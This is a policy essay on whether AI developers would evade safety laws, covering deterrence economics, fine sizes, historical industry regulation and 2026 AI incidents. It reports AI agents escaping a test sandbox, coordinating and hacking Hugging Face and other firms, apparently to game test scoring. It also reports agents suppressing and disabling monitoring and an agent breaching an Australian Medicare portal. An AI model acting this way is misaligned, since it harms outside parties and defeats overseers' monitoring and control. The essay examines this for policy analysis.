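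The industry's role in Newsom's veto is less certain. Industry pressure probably contributed, since the industry wanted the veto, had access to him and used arguments like those in his message. He also later signed SB 53, which uses size thresholds, despite his stated objection to them. But Pelosi, Lofgren and some academic researchers also opposed the bill, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month of the veto.

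Party loyalty and the administration's opposition to state regulation explain why Utah's AI safety bill failed and Illinois's passed better than the companies' costs do. Both would have applied to the same large developers, and Illinois's law is more burdensome because it requires audits. If the cost to companies had decided the outcome, Utah's bill should have had the better chance. Instead, it died in a Republican legislature after a Republican White House opposed it, while the stricter law passed in a state that Democrats control.

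Industry may still have influenced the White House's position. When Trump signed the 2025 order, his chief AI adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and the order sought what technology investors were asking Congress for. But officials also cited China and disliked what they saw as left-wing bias in AI models. Those concerns could lead someone to oppose state AI laws even without a stake in AI profits. The administration's letter to Utah is therefore only weak evidence that a company asked it to stop a safety bill, though it is strong evidence that the administration stopped one.

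Safety rules became stronger between 2024 and 2026 even as AI became much more valuable, which also complicates the claim that AI's value creates resistance to regulation. California enacted a disclosure law a year after the veto, Illinois added audits, and members of both parties in Congress proposed letting an official suspend a dangerous model. The dangers became easier to see over the same period, which may have offset any growth in resistance. But the power to stop a release, which would cost developers the most, exists only in a bill that Congress has not passed.

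## Would AI companies evade the safety rules that pass?

A company that fails to defeat a safety law can still avoid obeying it. California's SB 53 has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same companies. If valuable AI weakens regulation partly through evasion, we would expect developers to break or sidestep these laws whenever compliance is burdensome enough.

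### When does breaking a rule pay?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in "Crime and Punishment" (1968), where he assumed that offenders weigh costs and benefits much as other people do. For a company, breaking a rule pays when

G > p × (F + R)

G is the profit the company gains by breaking the rule, and p is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes it. F is the fine, and R is whatever else the company loses once people find out, such as customers who no longer trust it.

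Suppose the company that sells the advice service has annual revenue of $60 billion, and a safety rule requires it to delay its next model by three months. The delay would cost it 10 percent of its revenue for those months, or $1.5 billion. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.8 billion here. If the fine is the only penalty, it deters the company only when the chance of punishment is above about 83 percent (1.5/1.8). If exposure would also damage the company's reputation and cost it $3 billion in lost business, the threshold falls to about 31 percent (1.5/4.8).

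The example counts lost revenue as lost profit, which exaggerates the temptation. If half the revenue would have gone on running costs, the gain is $750 million and the fine alone deters at 42 percent. But the delay could cost more than three months of sales if customers switched to a rival and stayed, and a regulator may not impose the maximum fine.

### How large are the fines?

American fines are far smaller.

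| Law | Maximum fine | Share of the $1.5 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 120% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.07% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.07%, then 0.2% |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.7%, then 2% |

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the California limit, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) gives the current New York limits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the higher limits that New York dropped. California had already lowered its maximum from $10 million while SB 53 was still a bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The company in the example earns $1 million in less than nine minutes.

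The American laws also require much less than a three-month delay. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about any of these. Publishing a framework costs little, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make a company do it. But the fine is too small to make a company add a safeguard that its own framework requires if doing so would delay a profitable release.

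A fixed fine also deters evasion less as AI becomes more valuable. If the company's revenue doubled to $120 billion, the same delay would cost it $3 billion, but California's fine would still be $1 million. The EU's maximum fine is tied to turnover, so it would double as well, and it would still take an 83 percent chance of punishment to deter the company.

### Breaking a rule

The clearest proven violations of AI rules involve chips rather than models. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The case involved a trader violating an export control, so it is weak evidence about whether frontier developers would skip safety tests.

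Some people smuggle goods even when the law scales the penalty to the deal. The civil fine for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. A smuggler who makes a 30 percent profit on a shipment would lose money on average if the chance of paying that fine were above 15 percent, and he may also go to prison. A U.S. Senate bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum fine to four times the value, which would lower that threshold to 7.5 percent.

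Nobody has proved that a frontier developer broke a safety law. The first public allegation came a month after SB 53 took effect, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

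OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked for supporters of SB 1047, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

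The dispute exposes a weakness in a law that makes companies follow their own plans. A company can write a vague plan, and it knows better than anyone else what the plan was supposed to mean.

### Designing around a threshold and moving away

A company can also change its product until the rule no longer applies. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, enough to avoid the restriction. This was legal until the government tightened the rule a year later.

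SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It counts computation for later fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the thresholds by training in stages or setting up a small subsidiary. There is no documented case of a developer holding a model below the computation limit to avoid the law, but more efficient training could keep models below it without anyone intending it. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

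Uber's self-driving car program is the best-documented case of a company moving an AI project to escape a safety rule. In December 2016 Uber began testing the cars in San Francisco without the required state permit, which cost $150 and obliged the holder to report crashes. Uber argued that its cars did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors, though nobody can know whether California's permit would have prevented the death.

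A frontier developer could escape a California rule on internal testing by doing the tests elsewhere. Escaping a rule on the models it sells in California would be harder, because the developer would have to give up customers there.

### Late disclosure

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to documents released to parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told the agency on September 10, at least 29 days after recording the incident, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

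The government was slow too. Its staff opened OpenAI's email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. The agency had not noticed the intrusion in almost three months, so it depended on the company to report it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

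SB 53's reporting rule would probably not have covered a breach like this one, even in California, and a company would then have had no need to evade it. The rule sets a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident". The definition covers deaths and injuries caused by a model that escapes control, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the same California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that incident also fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

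Two other features of SB 53 weaken the incentive to report. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. The public cannot request the reports and will see only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it also means that a company's reputation suffers little whether it reports an incident or fails to report one and nobody finds out.

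### Dropping a promise

Companies have also made promises that no law enforces. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?", scored 16 companies on their pledges, the first of which were made in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing how would have scored badly.

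Anthropic's policy had committed it to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026 the company publicly replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change broke no law, but it is still evidence that AI companies would evade safety rules, because competition had made the commitment harder to keep before anyone had tested it.

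SB 53 turns such promises into legal duties but lets companies change them. A developer that materially alters its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Critics can then see that a company has lowered its standard, but the attorney general cannot punish it for doing so.

### How did Volkswagen and Uber get caught?

Volkswagen and Uber are proven cases of deliberate concealment from regulators, and different people exposed them.

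From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran cleanly during the tests but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in 2013 by fitting measuring equipment to ordinary cars and driving them around California. They had been looking for data on clean diesel engines, and a small research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had paid for the work. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for over a year, and it confessed in September 2015 after they threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

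The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, far more than the software could have saved. The managers who approved the software either expected never to be caught or gave little thought to the penalty. Becker's condition explains the first mistake if they thought p was close to zero. It explains the second less well, because a fine cannot deter people who don't consider it.

Uber used a program called Greyball to hide its drivers from inspectors in cities where its service was illegal or restricted. The program identified likely officials by signs such as a credit card from a police credit union, then showed them cars that did not exist. *The New York Times* reported this in March 2017, citing current and former employees. Portland, Oregon, later confirmed that Uber had blocked 29 ride requests from city officials over two weeks in December 2014. Uber said it had also used the program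 to protect drivers from violent customers, and it banned the program's use against regulators.

An AI developer could imitate Volkswagen by training a model to do well on the questions a regulator is known to ask. Outsiders could catch this in a released model by asking different questions, much as the researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on ordinary roads. They cannot test an unreleased model this way, because only the company and its chosen testers have access. The models that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Australian portal were being tested internally, so outsiders learned what the models could do from the damage or from OpenAI.

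With AI, a company can also break a rule without knowing it. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A fine gives a company a reason to install better monitoring only if a regulator can tell that the old monitoring was inadequate.

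### Would customers pay for safety?

Companies have commercial reasons to make their models safe even where fines are low. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models these incentives with one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each business, the businesses decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally they compete for customers. Each business's cost per unit is

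c = a + b / n^β

where n is the total amount of useful safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers false legal advice loses money, so it will pay more for a safer model.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because it pays for all of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save ten businesses $3 million each. If the provider can recover only 30 percent of that $30 million through higher fees, it would earn $9 million, so it does not invest. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases investment,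 although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and assumes regulators enforce every rule perfectly, so the model cannot show whether companies would evade rules against catastrophe, though it suggests they might. The travel agency pays for a chatbot that does not embarrass it, but it has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that cannot help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be people who never dealt with the agency. Banks and hospitals have a stronger interest in preventing cyberattacks, since they are likely targets.

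### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under several laws, including strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The state asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Naming Altman personally put pressure on someone who would feel a fine on the company less than its shareholders would. In November four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over models that acted outside human control (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a court order rather than money. The claims in both suits are allegations.

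Older laws may also allow larger penalties than the new safety laws. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that he asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2020 a California judge counted more than 270,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of surgical mesh and fined the company $1,250 for each under the state's consumer protection laws, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced the sum to $302 million, which is about 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

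A company worth $200 billion that caused $2 trillion in harm could pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A law requiring developers to buy insurance could help, because insurers would want to inspect developers, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover the riskiest.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that regulation by insurance could work especially well for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers and competition already push companies to prevent smaller product failures. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents, so it makes people safer only if the insurer's inspections outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes set prices too low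 to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout does not expect the market to solve the problem unaided and recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees are often the only people who can see that a company is breaking a rule. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing covered employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. But the law covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who learned of a skipped test while working on something else would have less protection.

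Reporting also has to be worth the risk to the employee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. California offers no such reward under SB 53. Even 30 percent of the law's maximum fine would be only $300,000, and many employees of AI companies own shares worth millions. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. After the Hugging Face attack, Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers, as reported in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

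Outside auditors could look for violations without waiting for an employee to take that risk. Illinois already requires outside audits, and OpenAI has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. But an auditor who depends on a company for future work might approve whatever it does.

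"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes an experiment that measured this danger in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they checked cut their pollution. AI audits are harder because, unlike pollution, a model's danger has no agreed measure. A state could still easily copy the reform by collecting fees from developers and choosing the auditors itself.

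### Would a government that profits from AI enforce its own laws?

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the chance of punishment depends on one office in each state. If that office refuses to enforce its state's law, the law will not deter companies.

Bonta's lawsuit is evidence that a government will act against an industry that helps to fund it. The industry also brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But Bonta, the state's attorney general, doesn't write the budget and is elected separately from the governor, so he can gain from a popular lawsuit while someone else deals with any fall in revenue.

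The case also shows how much an investigation depends on the company's cooperation. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has. No court has ruled on either account.

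## When do profitable industries accept safety rules?

The aviation and drug industries bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, even though regulators can ground an airliner or refuse to approve a medicine. Cigarettes were profitable too, but the US government gained broad power to regulate them only in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. So profit alone doesn't explain which industries come under strict rules. It also matters who got hurt, how visible the harm was, whether companies acted together, and whether rules helped them sell their products.

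| Industry | People harmed | Visibility of the harm | Were companies united? | Did rules help sales? | From warning or disaster to main US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Customers | Low, since cancer took decades | Yes, for most of the period | No | 45 years (1964–2009) |
| Fossil fuels | Mostly people other than the buyer | Low for decades | At first | No | No national cap since the warnings of 1988 |
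| Finance | Customers and taxpayers | High in a crisis, low between crises | Often | Deposit insurance did | 22 months (2008–2010), partly reversed in 2018 |
| Aviation | Customers | Very high | Yes, in favor of early rules | Yes | 26 months (1956–1958) |
| Medicines | Customers | High in 1937 and 1962 | Mostly | Yes, because doctors trusted approved drugs | 8 months (1937–1938) |
| Cars | Customers and pedestrians | High for crashes, low for bad design | Yes, against | Only later | 10 months (1965–1966) |
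| Nuclear power | Mostly neighbors | Very high | Yes, after 1979 | Little | Licensing began in 1954, before the first commercial plant |

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 and agreed to respond together. In *The Cigarette Century* (2007), the historian Allan Brandt describes how the companies paid for research and publicity that made the science look unsettled. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs, and the same law stopped states from requiring a stronger one.

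Smoking harmed the tobacco companies' own customers, but cancer appeared decades after the first cigarette, and many smokers were addicted. The companies' resistance to regulation weakened when state governments sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Philip Morris, the market leader, later backed the 2009 federal tobacco law, while its rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964.

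Fossil fuels, like general AI, are useful to almost every industry. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Exxon's own scientists had expected it, and Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues (2023) found that 63 to 83 percent of the company's projections between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. Oil, coal and car companies nevertheless formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. BP and Shell left it in the late 1990s, but Congress still did not enact a national cap. The House passed one in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, and the Senate never voted on it. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 351 parts per million in 1988 to about 425 in 2024.

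Fossil fuel users had their own reason to oppose a cap, because it would have raised the price of driving and heating. A rule that makes a developer test its model costs users far less. Fossil fuels are therefore a better guide to what would happen if governments tried to limit how much AI people use than to what would happen if they required testing.

### Banks before and after 2008

About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. Congress responded with federal deposit insurance, which the American Bankers Association opposed, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. The insurance saved the bankers' business by giving customers a reason to leave their money in the bank, so an industry can evidently misjudge which rules will help it.

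Resistance returned as the memory of the crisis faded. In 1999 Congress removed the barrier between ordinary banks and investment banks, and in 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) calculated that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial regulation in July 2010.

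Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the weaker supervision that followed the 2018 law. It also found that supervisors had noticed problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

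### Planes, medicines and cars

Aviation industry leaders urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought commercial flying could not reach its potential without federal safety standards, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's own history. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress passed a law creating a stronger regulator in August 1958. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and navigation account for part of the improvement.

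Even the aviation industry weakened its own oversight. The US regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and most other countries grounded the model before the United States did.

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test it. Officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A drug bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933 passed within eight months of the deaths.

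The next major change followed a drug disaster that the United States largely avoided. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children, but few of them were American because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it. The story became national news in July 1962, and within three months Congress passed a law requiring proof that drugs work. A review of 3,443 older products later found nearly a third of them ineffective. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

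Carmakers fought harder against safety rules. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966. The scandal led Congress to pass a general car safety law that September. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, though safer roads and fewer drunk drivers also helped. But the industry delayed one expensive requirement, airbags, for almost 30 years. In 1969 officials first proposed a rule that would lead to airbags, but they did not become mandatory in all new cars until the 1998 model year. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, were among the airbag's most important supporters.

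### Nuclear power

The US government licensed civilian reactors from the start, because people had seen what nuclear weapons could do. Nuclear companies also had few loyal customers to defend them, since electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died immediately, but by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the utilities believed another accident at any plant could close them all. Federal law reinforced this shared risk by requiring every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's reactor. The institute announced each plant's grade in front of other companies' chief executives, and the industry's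 insurer used the grades to set premiums. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s.

Strict rules contributed to the nuclear industry's decline, but utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident because demand was growing slowly and costs were rising. In May 2025, as data centers were raising demand for electricity, President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That fits the claim that governments relax safety rules when a technology becomes more valuable to them.

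### The Hugging Face break-in

AI had its own near miss in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions, could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

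Axios describes the attack as an attempt to score higher on the test. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Either could be true without anyone having told the agents to attack Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone whose company sells AI, but the attack could be a warning even if he is wrong about the date.

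### Would an AI accident have the same effect?

Accidents have led to strict rules fastest when they obviously killed customers. The Hugging Face victims were businesses, and most people who use ChatGPT lost nothing. When chatbots have harmed their users, legislators have mostly responded with rules on companion chatbots for children and on mental health advice. But a large cyberattack would hit banks and hospitals, which could then push for AI safety rules as insurers pushed for airbags, because they are organised, have money and would rather prevent the harm than pay for it.

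Somebody also has to know whose product caused the accident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If criminals had used a model they downloaded and altered, investigators might never have identified it. A biological attack could be even harder to trace, because the attacker might have learned some steps from a chatbot and others from textbooks. The chatbot's developer could then dispute its share of the blame for years, as cigarette companies did.

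Amodei wants every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them", which is how the nuclear utilities came to think after 1979. AI companies have less reason to think this way, because they may gain from a rival's accident. A customer who loses trust in OpenAI can move to Anthropic or Google the same day. Rivals would share the damage only if the public turned against all AI or the government restricted every developer.

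Rules could also reassure buyers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that widespread adoption depends partly on strong safeguards. A hospital can't inspect a model, just as a passenger can't inspect a jet engine, so it would find an outside certificate useful. But people were afraid to fly before federal aviation regulation began in 1926, whereas many millions already use chatbots. And a hospital mainly wants to know that the model gives correct answers and keeps records private, so it may not demand tests for catastrophic risk.

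By early December, nearly five months after the break-in, Congress had passed no AI safety law. Of the disasters above, only thalidomide led to a safety law within that time, so the delay is not yet evidence that AI is an exception.

### What if the first grave accident cannot be undone?

Aviation became safe partly because each crash killed a limited number of people and investigators learned from it. This method fails if the first grave AI accident is an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. The chance that a law arrives in time is then roughly

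P = w/(w + c) × e^(−cd)

where w is the number of serious warnings expected per year, c is the yearly rate of irreversible catastrophes, and d is the number of years between the first warning and an effective law. The first part is the chance that a warning comes before a catastrophe, and the second is the chance of getting through the delay.

Suppose w is 0.9 and c is 0.1, figures chosen only for illustration. If legislators take two years, about as long as they took after the Grand Canyon collision, P is 74 percent. If they take 45 years, as with tobacco, P is 1 percent. The calculation assumes, probably too optimistically for AI on all three counts, that every warning leads to a law, that the law works completely, and that the danger stays constant while legislators debate.

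The alternative is to require proof of safety beforehand, as drug law has done since 1938. Nuclear licensing suggests that a government can impose this requirement before any civilian disaster if it already believes the danger is real.

### What AI workers and companies asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026), ask the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and said it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future" (quoted by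 thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

On September 9, OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national regulation based on a model's capabilities, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected the request to the behavior of the company's own agents, although Lehane emphasized AI that speeds up AI research more.

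Amodei's essay followed three days later. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, though not stop training them. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits. Finally, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

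Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". In this dispute, the companies asked for restraint and the government refused, which one would not expect if profit-seeking companies were the main obstacle.

A company can want a safety rule without being willing to follow it alone. Suppose two developers each earn $5 billion if both race and $7 billion if both slow down, because slowing avoids costly accidents. If only one slows, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $9 billion. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each earns $2 billion less than if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of more than $3 billion for racing would make slowing the better choice in every case, so both companies could sensibly lobby for the fine while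 continuing to race.

They might also make such an agreement privately, but competition law may forbid it. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Lehane said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no exemption to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He cited airlines as a precedent.

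### Do they mean it?

Some evidence points to sincere concern. In 2024, workers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already asked for the right to warn the public about "serious risks" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The 2026 statement had 1,134 signatories when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 267 of them were anonymous. The anonymous signatories gained no publicity, and many employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But the statement asks for tools rather than for a slowdown now, so signing it required little sacrifice.

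OpenAI lost time by pausing some of its training after the break-in, but it also needed that time to repair its security, so the pause is only moderate evidence of concern about the public. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, but thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators would also need the power to make a company act on their findings. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to make the bank act on theirs.

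The bills that each company supported are better evidence than its statements.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to avoid duplicate rules, but a year later asked it to add a duty | Supported it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported it | Supported it |
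| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Supported independent audits but warned of confusion | Split from OpenAI and Google |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Supported its mandatory audits | Circulated its own draft with weaker powers |

### Fear of lawsuits and of the government

A company that feared lawsuits would want a law that protected it from them if it followed the rules. Lehane's September statement includes no request for such protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that compliance with an AI law should not shield a company from liability. Fear of lawsuits may still help explain the timing of OpenAI's call, because the break-in exposed the company to new claims. Meeting a federal standard can also help a company persuade a court that it took reasonable care, even if the law gives it no immunity.

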